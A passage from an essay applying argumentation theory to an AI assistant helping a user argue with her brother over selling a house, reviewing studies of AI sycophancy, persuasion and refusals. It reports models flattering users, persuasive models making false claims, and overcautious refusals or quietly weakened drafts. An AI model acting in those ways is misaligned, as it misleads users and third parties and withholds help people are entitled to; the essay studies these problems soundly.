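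The types also differ in how open people have to be. Walton says people who deliberate must be willing to share their preferences and information, while in a persuasion dialogue they present only what helps their case. Negotiators may be even more guarded. In an example from Wen and Zhai, a seller wants $50 for a handmade item and a buyer offers $40. When the buyer asks about the market price, the seller replies that the market price is no measure of the item's value. Ben might sidestep a question about rents in the same way if he thought he and Anna were bargaining, but she would have good reason to complain if they were deliberating.

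The burden of proof, the duty to support a claim, varies too. Walton describes how it works in each type:

- In persuasion, people settle at the start who has to prove what, and anyone who makes a claim along the way has to defend it if challenged.
- In inquiry, everyone shares the burden and the standard of proof is very high, because people want to avoid having to reopen the question later.
- In deliberation, nobody has a burden at the start, because nobody has made a proposal yet. Anyone who makes one should be ready to justify it, but it only has to be better than the alternatives, even if only slightly.
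- In negotiation, the burden matters mainly when people break off to argue about a fact, as when a builder tries to convince a homeowner that the law requires thicker basement walls.

If Anna complains that Ben hasn't proved that letting the house is a good idea, her complaint is fair in a persuasion dialogue where he has taken that position. It is weak in a deliberation, because they have to do something with the house and she hasn't proved that selling it is a good idea either.

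Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford doubt that every claim in a persuasion dialogue needs its own burden of proof. They argue that a person who ignores a challenge only risks failing to persuade, which hardly amounts to a duty to answer. Walton concedes that they have a point, but replies that the burden has a clearer purpose when an audience, such as a jury, will notice which claims went undefended. Anna and Ben have no jury, though Anna may be treating the assistant as one.

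### Sorting out Anna and Ben

People often find it hard to tell persuasion from deliberation, because both can be about what to do. Walton discusses online debates on questions such as whether colleges should ban fraternities. The debaters have no power to ban anything, so they aren't deliberating, even though it looks as if they are. He concludes that people can also try to persuade each other about actions, so one has to identify the type of dialogue from what the participants are trying to achieve, not from the subject. If Anna argued with a friend about selling, they could only try to persuade each other, whereas she and Ben can decide whether to sell.

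Their dispute has at least four parts, and an assistant could ask Anna a question about each:

| Type | Part of the dispute | A question for Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Whether savings would earn more than the rent, and whether that is a good reason to sell | What does Ben think is wrong with your reasons? |
| Negotiation | When they might sell, or what Ben would pay for Anna's half | Would it be enough if Ben agreed to sell but still thought it was a mistake? |
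| Deliberation | What to do with a house that they both own | Would either of you consider anything besides selling or letting the whole house? |
| Eristic | Any old grievance between them, and the wish to "destroy" his argument | If Ben agreed to sell tonight, would you still want to send this message? |

The negotiation question is probably the best to start with, since Anna is unlikely to want to answer all four. If she says that Ben's signature would be enough, she may need an offer more than an argument. For instance, Ben could borrow £150,000 to buy her half. At 5%, interest would cost him £7,500 a year, leaving £2,500 of the £10,000 rent before tax and repayments. Anna would have her deposit and Ben would keep the house, without either having persuaded the other.

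If she wants Ben to think she is right, she needs an argument that starts from something he accepts. If she would still want to send the message after he had agreed to sell, they are fighting about more than the house, and better figures won't help much.

Her answers would tell the assistant what she is doing, but Ben may be doing something else. He might believe they are still working out a plan together while she is already bargaining. His last few messages would be better evidence than her summary of them. She may also misjudge herself, especially when angry.

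### Can people and models recognise the types?

Researchers first asked people about their own habits. Cionea, Hample and Fink (2013), in *Dialogue types*, developed questionnaires for persuasion, negotiation, information-seeking and eristic dialogue. *Dialogue Types And Argumentative Behaviors* (2014) added questionnaires for the other types and reported the answers of 286 American students. The students rated statements such as "I try to make a deal with the other person" and "I try to vent" from 0 to 100. Persuasion had the highest average, at 82, and eristic dialogue had the lowest.

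We would expect roughly that order if people were describing how they would like to argue, a problem the paper acknowledges. The students also did not clearly distinguish the types. Their average scores for deliberation, inquiry, negotiation and information-seeking were statistically indistinguishable, and those who said they deliberated were somewhat more likely to say they quarrelled. This makes it risky to ask users outright which kind of dialogue they are having.

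Trained observers do better, at least in classrooms. In *Walton's types of argumentation dialogues as classroom discourse sequences*, Rapanta and Christodoulou divided transcripts of 20 school lessons into 570 sequences and looked for information-seeking, inquiry, discovery and persuasion dialogues. On the lessons they both coded independently, they agreed 83.4% of the time. Their kappa was 0.796, on a measure that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. But only 48% of the sequences belonged to one of the four types. Another 10% began like one and went no further, and 42% were something else, mostly talk about organising the lesson. They also left out negotiation, deliberation and quarrels, the types an assistant would most need to recognise in a family dispute.

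The closest tests of language models use a different scheme, which labels individual moves in a dispute as, for example, facts, interests, proposals, appeals to rights or uses of power. In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 labelled conversations between people playing a buyer and a seller disputing a purchase. In a test on 25 conversations, it matched the researchers' labels 81% of the time. It did well on statements of fact and less well on references to people's interests.

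That figure probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the answer key was based on a model's own labels. The human annotators first tried to label the moves themselves, but they agreed so little that the researchers had them mark a model's labels as correct or incorrect instead. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) reports the same 81% for GPT-4o, but on the same collection of disputes, so it adds little independent support. These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may well do better, but a better model would not make it easier for people to agree on the right label.

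*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* also tracked how disputes develop. People mostly began with facts and moved on to interests, proposals and concessions, so a label that fits the first message may not fit later ones. When language models played the buyer and seller, most of them skipped the facts and went straight to proposals, though Claude did this less. An assistant that does this might offer Anna a compromise before finding out what she and Ben disagree about.

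Other systems try to predict whether a conversation will turn into personal attacks. Four models in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025) correctly classified 66% to 69% of Reddit conversations, and raised false alarms in 34% to 37% of those that stayed civil. False alarms make up a larger share of warnings when attacks are rarer. If one conversation in ten led to personal attacks, the most accurate model would catch about three-quarters of those conversations, but about four in five of its warnings would be false.

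Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, attribute many false alarms to systems that ignore the chance that a tense conversation will recover. They cut the number substantially, without losing accuracy, by separating the decision to warn from the estimate of risk. Existing systems also often perform poorly when the vocabulary changes, according to *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026), and siblings' texts differ from strangers' posts on Reddit. For now, an assistant that expects a quarrel should ask Anna a question rather than draw a conclusion about her or Ben.

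### Does critical discussion cover every use of argument?

Pragma-dialecticians apply the model of critical discussion to argumentation in general. In *Investigations And The Critical Discussion Model*, Blair (2006) objects that people also argue to find things out. In what he calls an epistemic investigation, a question has several plausible answers and at least one person wants to know which is best. Nobody has to hold an opinion or convince anyone. The investigators look for arguments for and against every answer, criticise those arguments, repair the ones they can, and revise the answers if the evidence warrants it.

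An investigation also has a different burden of proof. Once someone gives an argument, it stands until a critic finds a flaw in it. Otherwise each argument would need another to support it, without end. Investigators have no use for strategic manoeuvring, because they have nobody to win over.

Blair expects pragma-dialecticians to reply that an undecided person, being in two minds, is much like two people who disagree. He answers that being in two minds means having no opinion yet, which is different from having two opinions. People can disagree with what they thought last year, but not with what they think now.

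He does accept that critical discussion describes much of what happens inside an investigation. One can treat each possible answer as a standpoint that one person defends and another questions. *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020) illustrates how mathematicians combine investigation and critical discussion. A group that works out a proof together is conducting an inquiry, and a member who presents a proof to the others is trying to persuade them within that inquiry.

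Blair therefore calls the model a chameleon. In its original form it applies to people who disagree, but without some of its pragma-dialectical assumptions it can describe almost any exchange of arguments. He thinks Walton and Krabbe had already generalised it in this way by treating a dispute as a competition between positions, whether or not anyone present holds them. Unlike Blair, they still regard persuasion as the most fundamental kind of argumentative dialogue.

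Blair seems right that the purposes differ, and the difference matters in practice. In an investigation, Anna and Ben would have had to check their father's claim about house prices, even though neither doubted it. The difference also matters when a user hasn't made up her mind. If Anna had asked whether selling was a good idea, and the assistant had defended selling as if that were her standpoint, it would have given her a side in a dispute she was still thinking through.

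## Why not simply take the user's side?

The obvious way for the assistant to respond to Anna's request is to act as her advocate, writing the strongest message it can and leaving Ben to answer for himself.

### The case for advocacy

Anna is an adult in a lawful dispute about her own property. She knows her brother and her finances, while the assistant knows only what she has typed. Its limited knowledge is a reason not to condemn Ben, but also not to overrule Anna. Many people would be insulted if they asked for help with a letter and got a lecture on fairness.

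Some people also argue badly despite having a good case. They may be writing in a second language, freeze when someone raises their voice, or be up against a person who argues for a living. An employee with a grievance may face a personnel department and its lawyers. An assistant that helps the weaker person can bring the exchange closer to the conditions for a critical discussion, while a strictly neutral one would leave the imbalance as it was.

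Another argument for taking the user's side comes from the courts. In the adversarial system used in Britain and the United States, each side's lawyer argues for that side alone, and a judge or jury decides after hearing both. Defenders of the system argue that a lone investigator tends to settle on a theory early and interpret the remaining evidence in light of it, whereas two partisans will each find facts that the other would have missed. If partisans can serve a fair outcome in court, perhaps an assistant can take Anna's side in good conscience.

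### What a court has and a family lacks

The legal argument depends on everything else in the courtroom, and most of that is missing when two siblings text each other.

| Safeguard | In court | Between Anna and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A judge | Someone with no stake hears both sides and decides. | Nobody hears both sides and decides. |
| Two advocates | Each side can have a lawyer, who answers the other side's lawyer. | Anna has an assistant. Ben may not know that he is facing one. |
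| Disclosure | In civil cases, both sides usually have to hand over relevant documents, including unhelpful ones. | Anna chooses what to paste in. |
| Rules of evidence | The judge can exclude unreliable material, and lawyers can cross-examine witnesses. | Nobody tests Anna's account of what Ben said. |
| Duties to the court | A lawyer who knowingly misleads the judge can lose the right to practise. | No professional body can discipline the assistant. |

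Ben could get his own assistant, but there would then be two advocates and still no judge, and both people might come away more certain than before. *When the market asks no price*, an article on chatbots and psychology, cites the ELEPHANT benchmark, on which language models affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases. Researchers who supervise AI systems by having them debate each other include a judge for a similar reason.

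The comparison with lawyers also leaves out what they do in private. A competent lawyer argues the client's side in court, but before the trial tells the client which parts of the case are weak, what the other side will say and whether to settle. So the comparison supports arguing Anna's case to Ben, but not telling Anna that her case is good when it isn't.

People often run together three kinds of help that an assistant might give her:

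- **Telling Anna that she is right** affects what she thinks of herself and of Ben. When the assistant does it regardless of the merits, it is sycophancy.
- **Helping Anna state her case** puts her reasons into words that Ben can understand and answer.
- **Helping Anna defeat Ben** aims to make him give in, whether or not he has had a fair chance to reply.

One message could do all three, but the experiments mostly test them separately, and good evidence about one can be weak evidence about another.

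### Telling people that they are right

The best-known experiments on this are by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested how readily models excuse people, using 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The vote had gone against the poster in every case, but eleven models cleared the poster in 51% of cases on average.

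In an earlier version of the paper, which has the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they tested the models between March and August 2025 and had them answer these posts with only a verdict. A model that guessed would also have cleared about half the posters. People in the wrong therefore had about an even chance of being told they weren't, but the 51% alone isn't enough to tell whether the models were flattering them or judging poorly.

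The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum where, again, the vote had gone against the poster, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a model for eight rounds. Everyone then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair things by apologising, making amends or changing their behaviour. The table shows the difference in ratings between approval and disapproval, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

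| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, with a reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. After a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an approving one. Neither a warm tone nor the belief that the reply came from a person made a detectable difference to these judgements. The approving replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the results.

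These are large effects for a few minutes' reading or conversation, but the comparison was between two extremes. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." There was no neutral assistant to compare with, so the gap could come from the praise, the blame or both. Cheng and colleagues also report that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval.

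Ibrahim and colleagues did compare the agreeing assistant with a neutral one, in an extra 1,099-person experiment on conflicts. After one conversation, people who had talked to the agreeing assistant blamed the other person no more than those in the neutral group did, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This suggests that disapproval accounted for much of the difference in the earlier experiments, but doesn't prove it, because the two teams measured different things. For example, someone can blame her brother no more than before and still feel less need to apologise to him.

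It also matters whether the participants owed anyone an apology. In the imagined dilemmas, the forum had at least ruled against them. In the live chats, nobody had heard the other person's side, and the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous disputes. Some participants may have done nothing wrong, and the disapproving model would still have pushed them to apologise. The live experiment is therefore better evidence that people are easily swayed than that the agreeing model led them away from the truth. This gives an assistant that has heard only Anna's side a reason not to rule for or against her.

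### What people want from an assistant

Respect for users' choices would be a stronger reason to take their side if people chose what they say they are looking for. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people how important various kinds of support would be when discussing a personal problem, either with someone close to them or with an AI. People cared much more about emotional support and recognition when the listener was human, but there was no detectable difference for practical advice and new perspectives.

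Yet when people could compare three assistants, the majority who chose the one that agreed with them were no more likely than the others to say their favourite had given the most useful advice. Cheng and colleagues found a similar preference for agreement. Their participants rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the approving model 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. They also often called it "objective" or "fair." In the experiment that varied the supposed source of the replies, the adviser's approval swayed people more when they saw the adviser as more objective.

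Flattery is hard to defend as respect for the user when she mistakes agreement for an impartial opinion. She doesn't know she is being flattered, so she hasn't chosen it in any meaningful sense. Anna may well want comfort, and there is little wrong in giving it if she asks for it.

Effects over a longer period are smaller and less certain. In the largest of their five main studies, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to an agreeing, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, many involving something unwise they had done or were considering. Compared with the neutral group, people with the agreeing assistant moved 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to treating it as an alternative to friends and family for advice. They were also a little less satisfied with their dealings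 with other people (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70).

They spent no less time with others, and the researchers found no difference in how humble they were about their own opinions. A fifth of a point on a satisfaction scale is small for one person, but it would matter more across a billion users if it lasted. Three weeks is too short to know whether the effect grows or fades.

Another result may matter more for disputes. After one conversation with an assistant about a personal situation, 592 people rated how they expected a talk about it with a friend, partner or relative to go. Those who had spoken to the agreeing assistant expected to need slightly more effort to be understood, and were more likely to feel they had already discussed the situation enough. These ratings were about talking to a confidant, not an opponent. But if Anna feels she has finished discussing the house before she has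 discussed it with Ben, the assistant has made a resolution less likely, even if everything it told her was true.

### Could an assistant win the argument?

Anna might not care about being told that she is right and might just want to win. There is now strong evidence that AI can persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched thousands of people in the UK with either an AI or a human persuader for a text conversation of about 15 minutes. Participants did not know which they had. Before and after the conversation, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten political positions. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

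Ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points more than the control conversation did. The winners of a persuasion tournament shifted them by 7.2 points, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and stood to win up to £1,000, but AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. It also outperformed professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI came to support it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

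The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had since had extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across human and AI persuaders, the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved.

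This would limit what Anna gains from a single text message to Ben. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier experiments in which a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. With GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Even so, the AI that wrote at human length did as well as coached elite debaters, who were about twice as persuasive as ordinary people. If Anna argues about as well as most people, a short message written by an assistant may still be considerably more persuasive than her own.

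The persuasion may not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the 2026 experiments on opinions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21p more than the control group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7p more. Neither effect was detectable four and a half months later. This might not trouble Anna, since she needs Ben to sign only once, but Ben might mind a good deal if he returned to his old opinion after the house was gone.

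A formal debate is closer to the contest Anna seems to have in mind, because the aim is to beat an opponent in front of others. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 written Oxford-style debates between 20 experienced human debaters and Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. Five people judged each debate without knowing who had written what. The model won 51.2% of the time and came sixth out of 21 on average score. It tended to score higher than the humans for clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same for evidence, originality and how convincing it was. Current models are much stronger, so these results are best read as a lower limit on what AI can do in a debate.

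In all these experiments, the AI addressed people directly. None of the participants was in Anna's position, sending a relative a message an assistant had drafted. In the 2026 experiments, the researchers disabled copying and pasting so that human persuaders could not use AI text. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and the subject was national policy. Ben has known Anna all his life, and he may notice at once that the message doesn't sound like her.

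The extra training for the debaters was the closest thing to a test of coaching. For eight hours, 43 of them could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. These debaters were already among the best in the world and may have had little left to learn, so the result doesn't rule out larger gains for someone like Anna.

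### Are more persuasive models less accurate?

In the 2025 experiments, they often were. Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models try to persuade nearly 77,000 people on 707 political issues, using a range of strategies, and then checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims. The most persuasive strategy was to provide plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model had only an instruction to be as persuasive as it could. But it also led to more errors:

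| Model | Accurate claims when told to provide facts | Accurate claims with other strategies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The errors do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims also had no additional effect on persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation for the errors is that a model that has to produce many facts starts to run out of true ones. In one test, training a model to imitate successful conversations made it more accurate and no more persuasive, so accuracy and persuasiveness don't always trade off. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human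 persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

Participants were not reliable at noticing false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. They also felt that they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Making too many claims is a problem even if they are all true, because Ben needs a real chance to question each one. An AI that makes 37 claims in six or seven replies gives him five or six to deal with each time. He may give in while he still has doubts, just because he can't keep up. Giving him a few reasons that he can check would be more useful.

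Tailoring messages to the individual did little in the 2025 experiments. Telling the model about a person's views and background added less than half a point on average. Anna might still gain more from suiting her argument to Ben, because she knows much more about her brother than his age and party. The experiments don't show how much that knowledge would add.

### Helping people put their own case

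Evidence about people who use AI to speak for themselves is scarcer and mixed. In the most encouraging study, described in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), Shin and Kim ran more than 820,000 consumer complaints to financial companies through an AI detector. The share probably written with AI rose from almost nothing to about 5% after the release of ChatGPT. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), which also reviews the study, 56% of the likely AI-written complaints won compensation, compared with 37% of the others.

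People who turn to AI may have stronger complaints or be more persistent, so the writing may not explain the whole gap. Shin and Kim therefore also had ChatGPT rewrite real complaints and asked people how likely each version was to succeed. The average rating rose from 2.8 to 3.5 out of 7. This is better evidence that clearer wording helps, because the rewrites were meant to keep the facts the same, although the ratings came from participants in an experiment rather than companies with money at stake.

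Evidence from lawsuits, however, suggests that using AI to argue one's side may not improve the chance of winning. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined about 2.8 million civil cases in US federal courts. The share that people brought without a lawyer rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% afterwards. In a smaller sample of complaints, those that looked AI-written cited more law than the rest but were no more likely to win. Judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others.

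The study doesn't show that AI harmed these cases. When drafting becomes easier, people may file weak claims they would once have given up on, and the study could only infer from the text who had used AI. Still, the two sets of results are reasonably consistent. A clear and polite letter can persuade a company's complaints handler, but a judge has to decide whether the claim is legally sound, and a long list of citations won't make it so. Help with wording seems most useful to people whose difficulty is with wording rather than with the claim itself.

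Experiments on negotiation have found no clear benefit from AI advice. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), groups negotiated either unaided or with an AI that advised them, coached them or acted for them. Groups without AI averaged 0.537 on the study's measure of how well the whole group did. The adviser added 0.006 and the coach 0.026, differences that could easily be due to chance. The AI that negotiated for people added 0.084, but this gain was also uncertain after the researchers adjusted for making several comparisons. The margins of error were too wide to rule out a worthwhile effect, which for the coach could be a gain of nearly a fifth.

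In *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025) had 267 people prepare for a negotiation at work with a purpose-built AI coach, ChatGPT or an ordinary handbook. The results did not support the assumption that AI would be better. People liked rehearsing with it, but they often found its advice wordy and scattered, and some came away unsure or overwhelmed. An assistant helping Anna state her case could start by keeping its advice short.

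For Anna, that might mean a message explaining that she needs her half of the money for a deposit and asking Ben what worries him about selling. The assistant could tell her separately what the savings calculation leaves out, and that Ben is likely to notice. It would be taking her side, as a good lawyer would, while giving Ben reasons he could answer.

None of this guarantees that the help goes to the person who needs it. Cohen-Sasson found that the rise in lawsuits without lawyers did not correspond closely to the groups with the least money. A personnel department can use an assistant as easily as an employee can, and an assistant that hears only one side often can't tell which side is weaker. Anna has worked out the figures and knows what she wants to say, but Ben has trouble explaining why he can't let the house go and may be the one who needs an advocate.

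## When should an assistant refuse or stay out?

An assistant that can't tell whether Anna or Ben is the weaker side might do better to stay out. Staying out could mean refusing any involvement in the dispute, writing Anna's message without saying whether she is right, or writing the message but leaving out one tactic, such as an insult or a false claim.

### Refusing altogether

The best argument for a complete refusal is that the assistant would be helping Anna against Ben without having heard from him. An assistant that refuses can't flatter her or misrepresent him, and she might ring him instead. It also treats people alike, which has some value when both sides of a dispute may be using the same assistant.

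But refusing to help either side favours whoever is content with things as they are, and that is often the stronger party. If neither sibling does anything, the house stays unsold, which suits Ben better than Anna. He can block a sale without writing anything, while she has to make a case for one. A tenant whose landlord has kept the deposit is in a position like Anna's, because the landlord already has the money.

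A refusal may not keep AI out of the dispute either. Anna can open another assistant that is more likely to "destroy" her brother's argument. Other people will give up, including some with a legitimate complaint. Surveys of employers count only the grievances that employers receive, so they miss the abandoned ones.

### Helping without a verdict

An assistant that has heard only from Anna can still state her reasons clearly, but it can't fairly call Ben selfish. Withholding a verdict also leaves the decision to the people it affects.

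Neutrality can become evasion, though. If Anna asks whether £10,000 a year is a lower return on £300,000 than 4.5%, the assistant should say yes. A neutral reply can also mislead, because people often take it as approval, as Cheng and colleagues reported. The assistant would be clearer if it told Anna that it has heard only her side and can't judge Ben's behaviour.

The assistant can still give Anna advice that depends on what she values. A reader commenting on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a post about the first version of OpenAI's rules for its models, suggested separating facts from value judgments and saying "if X is what you value then do Y" whenever possible. The assistant might tell Anna that a sale makes sense if she needs a deposit this year, but that she could wait if keeping the peace with Ben matters more.

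### Leaving out one tactic

An assistant can decline a single objectionable tactic and still help with the rest of the request. Anna, for example, may have good reasons to sell but want to open with an insult. The ten rules of critical discussion are a fairly specific list of things for the assistant to watch for.

The assistant has to recognise the tactic, which is difficult. An overcautious assistant might remove even a fair warning that Anna may go to court. It might also soften the message without telling her, so that she sends something weaker than she asked for, believing it was the assistant's best effort.

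### What developers' rules say

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude, says that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" and that the risk of too much caution is just as real as the risk of harm or dishonesty. That makes a blanket refusal to help with family disputes hard to defend.

The constitution distinguishes a model's principals, on whose behalf it acts, from other people whose interests it should also weigh. Anna is a principal, and Ben is presumably one of those other people. Users have the right to make decisions about their own lives. For example, if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it that way. A message to a brother is a harder case because he owns half of the house.

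Askell and colleagues don't count arguing a side at a user's request as lying. They want Claude to offer balanced information on contested political and moral questions, to avoid volunteering its own opinions by default, and to be able to make the strongest case for views it doesn't hold. But Claude should not deceive third parties on a user's behalf, and if it declines a task, it should say so rather than quietly do a worse job. Under these rules, Claude could write a one-sided message for Anna but could not invent a quotation from a letting agent.

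OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which it last updated on 29 October 2026. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Those people would seem to include Ben.

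*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI example close to Anna's situation, in which a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't act as if the user had already made the decision it predicts. So ChatGPT could suggest that Anna wait until morning. If she still wanted the message tonight, her possible regret would not be enough reason to refuse.

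Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. The email example may be one of the easy ones. The case would be harder if Anna had thought calmly for a week and still wanted to humiliate her brother.

The October 2025 Spec, since replaced, covered contested questions in more detail. It listed refusing to engage with controversial topics among the ways a model might improperly steer people (OpenAI, 2025). The model was supposed to give context without taking a stance on most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, but to say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. If there were several significant views, it was supposed to present the strongest arguments for each. In one example, a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend. OpenAI marked the answer "Honestly?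 Yes." as a violation and preferred one that left the choice to the user. Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar in practice to the old one, so much of this probably still applies.

An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec also allowed one-sided requests, within limits. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a rule about presenting perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion and a ban on helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. In September 2025, OpenAI also adopted a refusal style called "safe completion", which its *Model Release Notes* describe as more helpful and transparent around safety boundaries. This style is closer to declining one tactic than to refusing the whole request.

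AI models don't always follow their developers' written rules. *SpecEval* (2025) reports significant gaps between what developers promise and what their models do, citing an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o overly sycophantic. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models don't yet fully reflect the October 2026 rules, according to a Reuters report cited in 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

### Do models treat both sides alike?

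The main published tests concern politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes one in which researchers wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same kind of help from opposing political positions. For example, one request might seek an argument that the Democratic approach to health care is better, and the other an argument that the Republican approach is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers matched in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, and graded refusals separately.

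Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness (97%), followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%). Grok 4 almost never refused, Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of the time and Opus 4.1 5%. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%. The grader was a Claude model and may have favored other Claude models, but GPT-5 agreed with its judgments of even-handedness 92% of the time.

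Refusals need to be scored separately from equal treatment because a model that refused everything would treat both sides identically. An overall refusal rate can also hide bias. A rate of 5% could mean that a model refused 5% of requests from each side, or 10% from one side and none from the other.

A month earlier, OpenAI had published a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from neutral to strongly partisan in either direction. OpenAI counted refusing a political question without a good reason as one of five kinds of bias. Another was presenting political opinions as the model's own. OpenAI found its GPT-5 models about 30% less biased on this test than their predecessors. According to a news article about the test, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, OpenAI acknowledged that people rating answers tend to prefer ones that match their own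 politics.

Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the scores are mainly useful as examples of how to measure the problem. They are also little evidence of whether a model takes its user's side, because an assistant that wrote equally ruthless messages for Anna and Ben would be even-handed in Anthropic's sense.

### How do people react to a refusal?

Experiments suggest that people mind a refusal less when they get something useful with it. *"As an AI language model, I cannot"*, a 2024 study by Joel Wester and colleagues, compared several ways of turning down a request. Participants found brief, unexplained refusals more frustrating and less useful than the other styles. They generally appreciated refusals that steered them towards something else.

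Mingqian Zheng and colleagues reported a similar result in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), in which 480 people rated responses to potentially harmful requests. Giving general information without the details needed to act on it reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The person's actual reason for wanting the information made almost no difference.

Neither study was about disputes, and someone angry with a relative may take a refusal more personally. The ratings also don't show whether people would have tried another assistant or dropped the matter. But the studies give some support to leaving out an insult while helping with the rest, since Anna would still have something to send.

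### When argument is the wrong aim

Suppose a woman writes that her husband reads her messages, controls her bank card and has said she'll be sorry if she leaves. She asks how to persuade him to let her see her friends. Critical discussion depends on both people being free to speak, and she isn't. A well-argued message could put her in danger, and an assistant that made the husband's case to her might do worse harm. The assistant would do better to tell her that this pattern is dangerous and help her find a domestic abuse service that she can contact without him seeing. It has heard only her side, but it can do this without judging her husband, and she loses little if she turns out to be in less danger than it seemed.

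The user may also be the one making threats. If a man wants a message that will make his girlfriend too frightened to go out without him, the assistant should refuse altogether, because better wording would only help him frighten her.

People asserting a legal right have a different reason not to start a discussion. In England, a landlord usually has 30 days to put a tenant's deposit in an approved protection scheme, and a court can order a landlord who fails to do so to pay the tenant up to three times the deposit. The tenant doesn't have to convince the landlord that this law is fair. A short letter with the dates, the amount and a deadline would be more useful than exploring the landlord's view. The assistant should check that the right exists, though, because a confident letter claiming a right that doesn't exist could be expensive.

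In a pure clash of interests, there may be no standpoint to test. Suppose Anna and Ben each want their father's watch, and neither thinks the other is wrong to want it. They could settle the matter without either having to win an argument, by tossing a coin or by each writing down what the watch is worth to them. If Anna writes £400 and Ben writes £600, Ben could keep the watch and pay Anna £250, half of the average. Each would end up with £50 more than half of their own figure, since Anna would receive £250 and Ben would have £350 of value left after paying her. The payment method works only if both are reasonably honest about their figures.

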